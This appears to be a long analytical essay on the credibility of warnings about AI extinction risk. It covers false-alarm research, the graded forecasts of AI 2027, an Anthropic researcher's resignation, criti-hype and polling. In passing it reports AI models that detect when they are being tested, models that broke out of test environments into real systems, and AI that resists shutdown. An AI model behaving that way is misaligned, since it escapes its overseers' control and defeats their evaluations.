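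If Field is right, campaigners should explain the basic concepts to experts before arguing about the size of the risk. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about these concepts. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, who tend to know the terms and to be concerned, so they may account for part of the pattern. To find out whether knowledge causes concern, someone would have to teach the concepts to a randomly chosen half of a group of sceptical researchers and see whether their opinions changed more than those of the other half.

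## What failed predictions do to credibility

A warning that persuades people today can cost a campaign support later if it includes a prediction that fails. Critics of people who warn about AI often invoke the fable of the boy who cried wolf, whose neighbours ignored him when a real wolf came. In December 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had this problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. The argument has three premises:

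- Audiences remember the warning.
- When nothing happens, they count the quiet period against it.
- They extend their distrust to later warnings, including other people's.

Researchers have tested something close to this with weather warnings. The evidence on warnings of extinction is much thinner.

### False alarms about the weather

Many tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the country where false alarms were more or less common, using casualties from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people. Deaths are a better measure than opinions, but places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the analysis missed.

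People can react to false alarms without remembering them accurately. The actual rate of false tornado warnings in an American county predicts how residents respond to a warning, even though their impressions of that rate don't match it and they disagree about what a false alarm is.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a controlled test in which people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it raised false alarms by recommending salt on nights that stayed above freezing. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports 354 participants and a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. Making false alarms slightly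 rarer did not noticeably improve compliance, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast did, perhaps because a mild night doesn't contradict a 40% chance of frost.

The effect can be stronger outside the laboratory. Carnation, a small town in Washington state, lies below a dam whose warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew this was probably wrong.

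These results support the crying-wolf argument when a single source issues frequent warnings and people soon learn whether each one was right. Warnings of extinction come from many people, often without a date, so audiences see fewer clear failures. But a weather service regains some trust whenever a storm arrives as forecast, and nobody who warns of extinction can regain trust that way.

### How far trust should fall

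Audiences are right to count a period without catastrophe against a warning, but how much it should count depends on what the warner claimed. Suppose a listener thinks a warner and a sceptic are equally likely to be right. The sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% per decade, and five years pass without one.

If the warner said 10% per decade and the risk is constant, the chance of five safe years is the square root of 0.9, or 94.9%. On the sceptic's view, it is the square root of 0.999, or 99.95%. If the listener started with equal confidence in both views, then by Bayes' rule their confidence in the warner after five safe years is 0.949 / (0.949 + 0.9995), or about 49%.

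| Warner's claim | Chance of five quiet years if the warner is right | Listener's confidence in the warner afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% per decade, at a constant rate | 94.9% | 49% |
| 10% this decade, all of it in the last five years | 100% | 50% |
| 90% within five years | 10% | 9% |

The warner who said 10% has lost almost no credibility. If the risk is constant, about 220 years would have to pass without a catastrophe before the listener trusted that warner as little as they now trust the one who said 90%. By the same reasoning, the "over 10%" estimate by a team leader at the AI company Anthropic could remain credible after many years without one.

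The constant-risk assumption is doubtful for AI, because the danger presumably grows as the systems become more capable. As the middle row shows, if all the risk lies in the later years, the early years provide no evidence about it. But a warner has to say in advance that the risk comes later. Someone who keeps moving it into the future after each period without a catastrophe has made a claim that nobody can test. The assumption doesn't affect the warner who said 90%, because that claim covered exactly the five years that passed, however the risk was spread across them.

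The example also implies that a moderate warner should gain credibility when an extreme one fails, unless the listener thinks that both relied on the same bad reasoning. Suppose the listener starts with three equally credible people: the sceptic, the constant-risk warner who said 10% and the warner who said 90%. After five quiet years, confidence in the 90% claim falls from 33% to 5%, while confidence in the 10% claim rises from 33% to 46%.

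Real audiences may not distinguish a warning of risk from a firm prediction. Someone who hears "10%" as "this is going to happen" will see a failed prediction whenever the event does not occur, even though nine times out of ten it will not occur after an accurate warning of a 10% risk.

### Dates, doubt and attention

The climate movement has made many predictions with specific dates. In *Apocalypse now* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), they collected 79, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. Of these, 48 had expired by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong. Fischbeck was troubled that so many of the forecasters had never admitted any uncertainty about the date.

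Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than others did, so the forecasts the public was most likely to see came disproportionately from people with less expertise. When a warning fails, audiences may therefore remember mainly the most confident version and hold it against everyone who gave a more careful one.

Rode and Fischbeck counted forecasts and measured online attention, so their study doesn't show whether anyone's trust fell. The career of the biologist Paul Ehrlich suggests that failed predictions don't always reduce trust. In 1968 he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines didn't occur on that scale, but he won a MacArthur fellowship in 1990 and journalists kept interviewing him for decades. Forecasters can also lose credibility without a predicted date passing,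 as happened with nuclear winter when other scientists built better models.

Campaigners might avoid stating uncertainty for fear of sounding weak. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, on whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. Some readers saw only a statistic on a subject such as migration, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal caveat that the number might be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that numerical uncertainty doesn't reduce trust in the source, which slightly overstates the result.

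The result may not carry over from migration figures to the date of human extinction, where a range is much stranger. The experiments also did not test whether people act on an uncertain warning. Some AI safety advocates argue that hedging never brings urgent political action, and Rode and Fischbeck's finding on attention partly supports them. A confident date may attract an audience now but lead to a visible failure later.

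Rode advises forecasters to earn belief in large predictions by first getting small ones right. This means making shorter-term, less grand forecasts often enough for the public to judge the forecasters' calibration (how well their stated probabilities match what happens).

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known dated forecast about AI, comes close to following that advice, although it is far from modest. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which AI exterminates humanity and one in which people slow down and keep control. It includes many specific numbers so that readers can check it along the way.

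The title *AI 2027* was more definite than the forecast. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the single most likely year, but the authors' medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was 50%, were later. Scott Alexander said so at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and suggested treating the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". In November 2025 the authors added a note to the top of the scenario to prevent misunderstandings, but by then many readers had presumably taken the title literally.

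In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the numerical measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The table gives some of the results and a revenue comparison for 2026 from Todd’s *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
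|---|---|
| 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue running at $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's revenue running at $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

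A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centre construction. On the measure most important to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, the authors' own estimate was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since overtaken the forecast. The critic had a good point at the time, and a scenario about AI accelerating its own development can still be right about revenue but wrong about the acceleration.

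FutureSearch, whose forecasters had contributed to the project, describes how the authors' median forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that replaces human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group thought progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

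The largest revision came in November. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

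METR's estimate is rough (it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times), and METR published it quickly and warned of possible errors. Still, the objection about research speed looks much weaker than it did in the spring. The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, and they have published their misses, as honest forecasters should. A hostile reader could still treat these revisions as a way to avoid ever being wrong, a suspicion that would be fair if the dates had only moved later each time a deadline approached.

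None of this confirms the ending in which everyone dies. The checks so far cover how capable AI is and how much money it makes, but extinction also depends on whether AI systems turn against people and whether people can stop them. By saying the milestone is likely in 2027, the authors have moved towards the bottom row of the earlier table. If 2027 ends without it and nobody has slowed down, their credibility should suffer.

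### The backlash after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". In the statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he said that the predicted rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its competitors far behind, had not happened. He said the leading models were performing about equally well and kept overtaking one another. His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further, calling the idea of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong".

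Sacks had a point about competition, since *AI 2027* gave one company a larger lead than any company has had. But it placed the take-off in 2027, so he was counting a quiet period against a forecast that was not due for well over a year. He added a caveat, which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes: "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change."

GPT-5 was disappointing partly because people had expected more. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* points out that the model was on the exponential trend in METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. Some people who worry about AI did revise their views. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a safety researcher lowered their estimate of the probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought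 the unusually fast progress that had seemed possible. That was a reasonable response to the evidence, and a much smaller change than declaring the whole concern refuted.

Critics also count as failed predictions some things that were never predictions. One AI safety writer asked on Twitter for specific forecasts of AI catastrophe that had since failed, and received none that met the writer's standard. The search was weak because most of the people who saw the request shared the writer's views. However, the replies included proposals to regulate systems that now look harmless. For example, a 2023 report by the non-profit The Future Society set the threshold for a category of potentially dangerous models so low that it covered some already in public use. Asking for precautions against a possible danger is different from predicting a disaster, but an audience may remember both as false alarms.

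The episode shows that opponents of AI regulation will use a disappointing product as evidence against warnings, regardless of the warnings' content. It doesn't show how much the wider public changed its mind. Engagious' focus groups suggest that a real incident can win back people who had dismissed such warnings.

### Sceptics' failed predictions

People who doubted rapid progress have also made poor predictions. The computer scientist Cal Newport published the essay *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* two weeks after GPT-5 was released. The question was fair, but AI did get much better over the following year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best AI score rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

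Todd compared many groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted something similar in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

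Marcus also accuses AI-risk advocates of crying wolf. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he worries that exaggerated claims about today's systems will leave people unprepared when human-level AI does arrive. He may be right about that even though he was wrong about mathematics.

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, so he has some interest in the conclusion that critics were too complacent. He also lists his own wrong predictions, most of which underestimated the speed of progress. But "almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results on several tests and found them mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath, for instance, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear exception was a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

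The best-publicised failed predictions that overstated what AI could do mostly come from people who run AI companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the claim by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. These five predictions were chosen for their prominence, so they don't show how accurate forecasters are in general. But Musk also warns about AI's dangers, and Hinton now warns of extinction. Listeners who remember that they oversold what AI could do may discount these warnings.

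### Averted disasters and missing witnesses

A warning can look false because people acted on it. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and would treat 2000 as 1900, which could cause failures in banks, hospitals and power grids. Programmers had been working on the problem for years before most of the public heard of it, and a United Nations centre coordinated preparations among countries. When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

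Distinguishing an averted disaster from a false alarm requires looking at places that did little to prepare. Italy and some other countries spent far less on the year-2000 bug than the United States and also had few problems. That suggests part of the American effort was unnecessary, though those countries also benefited from corrected software that others had paid for. So far, AI-risk advocates can seldom argue that precautions averted a disaster. When they asked for a six-month pause in 2023, companies carried on, so a pause can't explain why no catastrophe followed.

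Rode and Fischbeck note that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure", because nobody would be left to record a success. Every list of expired extinction forecasts will therefore show a success rate of zero, however good or bad the forecasters were. The Bayesian example avoids part of this problem because it uses the probability each person placed on the quiet years instead of counting hits. But it treats survival as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers dispute because people could never have observed the alternative.

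Nobody would survive to confirm a prediction of human extinction, but forecasters can also predict events that people will live to see, as *AI 2027* did with revenue and coding tests. A good record on those predictions doesn't necessarily extend to the rest of a warning. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and found that its technical forecasts mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't. The most useful near-term predictions would be about the danger itself, such as how often next year's AI systems will resist being shut down in a specified test.

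## When the warning comes from inside an AI company

Outsiders can check very little about AI systems that a company has not released. The company's staff train and test those systems, so they know more than almost anyone else who might give a warning, and some of them lose money or a career by speaking up. Both are good reasons to listen. But a machine that could end humanity would have to be extraordinarily powerful, so an insider's frightening claim can also help sell the product or the company's shares.

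An insider's warning is stronger evidence of danger if the insider would be unlikely to give it when the danger was small. Suppose an employee has a 60% chance of speaking out if the danger is serious and a 20% chance if it is not. Hearing the warning should then triple the listener's odds that the danger is serious. But if the company profits from the warning whether or not it is true, its staff might have a 60% chance of giving it in both cases, and the listener would learn nothing about the danger.

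### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons on X. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately".

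Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call the work fake. In his account, researchers see the dangers but carry on because they think a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

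Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right about what researchers believe. He personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also said the risk from present models was low, a statement that Common Dreams reported and many other outlets left out.

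Coxon's decade ends in 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036, and Hubinger did not say how much of his 10% fell in the first few years. He therefore backed Coxon's account of the danger more clearly than the 2030 deadline.

### What Coxon could testify to

Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, and even the AI critic Gary Marcus accepts his account of their beliefs. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) considers it the most important part of the thread and concludes that at least some companies really believe they are building something dangerous.

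Coxon gave much less evidence about how the companies behave. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that he produced no emails, screenshots or specific examples. Forlini quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed nothing private about their practices. That seems right, and it may explain why he produced no documents, since he objected to the race itself, which anyone can see, and not to a particular breach of the rules.

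His most concrete claim about the technology was that AI models detect when researchers are testing them. He called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", but did not say how often it happens or how researchers can tell. The public had better evidence from that summer. According to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

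Both men offered testimony about the danger itself. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and he did not show how he reached it. The earlier calculation about quiet years suggests such a figure could remain credible for a long time, but it gives no reason to believe the figure in the first place.

Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong. He left Anthropic two months before he would have owned any of its shares, and weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. He did keep his OpenAI shares, which might rise in value if people believe AI is immensely powerful.

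Other insiders made it harder to dismiss him as an eccentric. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. But these people have read the same arguments and often worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent judgments would be. Employees who disagreed also had less reason to post. A letter from July 2026 is better evidence that concern is widespread, because more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it. However, it asked the American government only to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which someone could want without expecting extinction.

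### Why this warning spread

More senior people had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. The table draws on Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

| Who left, and when | Position | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Pioneer of neural networks at Google | Left so that he could speak freely; has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20% | None given; he spoke to the *New York Times* |
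| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Safety researcher at OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Leader of a safeguards team at Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Researcher at Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Over 100 million within days |

The counts cover different periods. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* puts Coxon's total above 110 million views in the first week, and Forlini had it above 150 million two days after he posted. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) gives Sharma more than 14 million, far above the early figure. Coxon therefore had more than a hundred times Sharma's views on the early counts, but only about ten times on the highest ones. Lichtenberg also mistakenly treats 100 million views as 100 million accounts,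 though one user can view a post several times.

Colleagues' support probably helped Coxon's post spread. Hubinger's reply drew 37.2 million views, six times as many as Leike's post. Leike had not been alone either, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in the same month amid disputes over safety. But a second resignation is less startling than a serving head of alignment giving odds of extinction and admitting that there is no plan. However, Hubinger may have replied partly because Coxon's post was already spreading.

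The public was also angrier about AI than it had been in 2024. Lichtenberg cites several pollsters who found that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. In the first three months of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already resented the industry might have been more willing to believe the worst about it, although worrying about electricity prices is very different from fearing extinction.

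Anger alone can't explain the difference. The July letter came out months after opinion had turned, and after news of models escaping their test environments. OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic signed it, but it drew no comparable political response, perhaps because a young man giving up his job makes a better story than a request for tools.

Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A related process, the information cascade, can happen even when everyone reasons well. Someone who sees thousands of people endorse a claim may sensibly give the crowd's judgement more weight than their own, without knowing that most of the crowd also deferred to others. Small accidents,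 such as which well-known account shares a post first, can start either process.

Cascades probably played some part in Coxon's success, but they can explain almost any viral post afterwards, and the idea could not have predicted that his would succeed where Sharma's had failed. With only one such success to study, nobody can separate luck from the effects of Hubinger's reply, the summer's incidents and the anger over data centres.

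Reach doesn't measure credibility, partly because a cascade can amplify a false claim as easily as a true one. The 110 million views include those of people who scrolled past, laughed, or shared the post to attack it. Hinton is better qualified than Coxon by almost any standard, so his warning should have travelled further if reach tracked credibility. Similarly, the gloomy text in the 63-country climate trial greatly increased sharing but barely changed belief.

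### Criti-hype

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology but presents the promised benefits as dangers. Writers now often apply the term to companies' own warnings. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech" and accuses Coxon and Hubinger of it. Jones still takes seriously the risk that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he worries that exaggeration makes the public suspect that every warning is a ploy to sell shares.

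Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. AI companies need investors to believe that they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and a warning that it could wipe out civilisation implies that it can also handle routine work such as answering emails. Serazio accepts that the risk may still be real.

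Coxon's conduct is good evidence against the charge of deliberate marketing, at least on Anthropic's behalf. He gave up his stake in the company and said he was leaving the industry. Hubinger still worked there, so his motives are easier to question, but an advertiser would be unlikely to announce that the company has no plan for controlling its future product. Such an admission helps legislators who want to stop the company's work.

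This reply doesn't refute Serazio's version, because an honest warning could still attract investors. Marcus goes further and says that venture capitalists invest billions more every time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. Neither offers a comparison that could separate the effect of warnings from that of ChatGPT's success or rising revenue.

Most Americans don't seem to regard the warnings as a trick. A *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought the leaders believed what they said, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The poll measures credibility more directly than a view count does, but it covers only the leaders' honesty. Respondents might have judged Coxon differently, and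 they could think someone honest but mistaken.

### Expertise, mechanism and remedy

Marcus's main objection is that the argument doesn't explain how every human being would die, even if machines became superintelligent and wanted to take over. Marcus has never seen a sophisticated explanation, and notes that Coxon has not given one. Hubinger did not give one either, according to GDN Online. Marcus adds that skill in training AI models doesn't make anyone an expert on war or on how societies respond to danger.

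People who share Coxon's fears do describe some routes to catastrophe, such as AI that helps terrorists design biological weapons, or that copies itself and resists shutdown. These accounts make a disaster easier to imagine, but they don't show that nobody would survive. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, was more careful, writing that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and that "most people could die". A permanent loss of control would meet the definition used for existential risk even if billions survived. Marcus's objection therefore weakens the claim that AI could kill everyone more than the case for precautions.

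In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects to the way journalists treated the claims. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and taught the public to assume that people who make a technology must understand its consequences. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god", rather than asking how anyone arrives at that figure.

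Ball is right that Coxon and Hubinger faced little scrutiny. His wider claim that the industry imposed the story on everyone else is less convincing, because his own examples include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and two leaders of a non-profit institute. The story could also be true even if the industry benefits from it.

Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence because it would take many technical breakthroughs, not just larger language models. The companies expect their models to find those breakthroughs by programming better versions of themselves. Jones says there is no evidence of such self-improvement. That claim is hard to maintain after Lifland and colleagues estimated in November how much AI was speeding up its own progress, although their estimate doesn't show that the process will end in superintelligence.

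Marcus had earlier put a different challenge to insiders, asking why people who truly feared extinction were building AI (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023). Insiders who stay usually answer that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful, whereas Coxon left. Their answer may be true, but it is also what people would tell themselves if they wanted to keep an exciting and well-paid job.

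Forlini also complained that Coxon did not tell the public what to do. Coxon proposed no law and named no project to cancel or executive to remove. A friend of Forlini's who reports on the arts asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini could find no answer in the post. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear would lead to terrible policy. Research on perceived efficacy supports Forlini's complaint, since frightened people need a response that they think will work.

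But Coxon did urge the readers with the most direct influence, researchers at AI companies, to ask whether they wanted to train a superintelligent system without understanding its mind, and to use the moment to "call for different conditions". Forlini concedes that a post without documents may make it easier for other employees to speak, because they wouldn't feel they had to prove a scandal. Someone who describes a danger well may also have no special knowledge of legislation, and others soon told the public to call their representatives.

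### Polls before and after the post

Americans' concern that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" seems to have fallen after the first wave of warnings. In April 2023, soon after a widely publicised open letter called for a pause in AI development, a YouGov (2023) poll found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question that November, the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% in a late 2024 survey with almost the same wording.

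YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Because the polls were three years apart, most of the increase among liberals may have come before Coxon's post, and concern among conservatives may have fallen and recovered in between. To isolate the post's effect, a pollster would need to ask the same people the same question shortly before and after it.

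Polls with different wording could easily mislead a campaigner who put them in order:

| Poll | Americans who agreed | What they agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity |
| *Politico*, mid-September 2026 | 63% | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity |
| Quinnipiac, late September 2026 | 73% | They are concerned about a potential threat to human survival |

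The figures seem to rise steadily, ten points at a time, but the statements also get easier to accept. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could call it moderate without thinking extinction likely, and someone who puts it at 1% could still be concerned because extinction would be so terrible. The first figure, from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), does show that fear of extinction was common almost a year before Coxon resigned. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The last figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which people worried much more about others using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening humanity.

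The gap between the parties also varies with the question. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

### Political responses

Politicians reacted within two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the insiders' warnings to support a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon's post very likely prompted some of these statements, since the politicians were responding to the news.

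The proposals often came before the warning. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill the week before Coxon resigned. A poll in which 68% of likely voters supported the bill came out the day after his post, so the pollsters had probably done most or all of their interviews before he published it.

Later in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded mandatory safeguards and a testing regime on 16 September.

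President Trump had dismissed talk of extinction, but on 29 September he met AI executives at the White House to discuss the technology. A photograph in Serazio's article shows Amodei watching Trump brief the press afterwards. Coxon's post three weeks earlier could have prompted the meeting, but so could events over the summer, when AI models broke into real computer systems and two governors restricted data centres.

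## From public concern to public action

Many Americans think AI might cause human extinction, but hardly any of them treat it as a leading political issue, and far fewer have protested. Some campaigners conclude that warnings of extinction don't move people to act, and that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead. Others think enough people already believe the warnings, and that someone needs to organise those people.

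### Believing without ranking

The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Another reported figure, that 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, implies that about 2% did both, 4% only named AI as a top issue, and 69% did neither.

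| Share of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Don't think it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the believers therefore ranked AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of everyone else. But the 2% in the table is the difference between two rounded figures, so the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. At 1%, believers would have ranked AI in their top two less often than other voters (4% against 7%), and at 3%, almost three times as often (11% against 4%). The poll can't show whether believing in the danger makes people give AI a higher priority, but roughly nine in ten believers, or more, put at least two other issues ahead of it.

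The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" is an overstatement. Someone who names rent and health care as priorities might still put AI third. Others may expect extinction centuries from now, or may have answered "likely" without much thought.

Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affecting their own lives. As evidence, he points out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Two industries are limited evidence for a general claim. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make the issue matter more to voters.

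The gap between belief and concern also existed in 2023. Wilson cites a Rethink Priorities survey from that year in which 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. Many of those people or their children could live another 50 years, so a distant date can't fully explain their lack of worry.

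Low salience is only part of the problem. Two per cent of American registered voters is more than three million people, but the largest protest devoted to the dangers of AI, in London in February 2026, drew about 300. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, called this shortfall a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a request for research funding on Manifund.

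### Testing six themes

Trippenbach and colleagues blame the subject of the warnings. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they couldn't give every message a high score. Each message appeared about 3,500 times on average.

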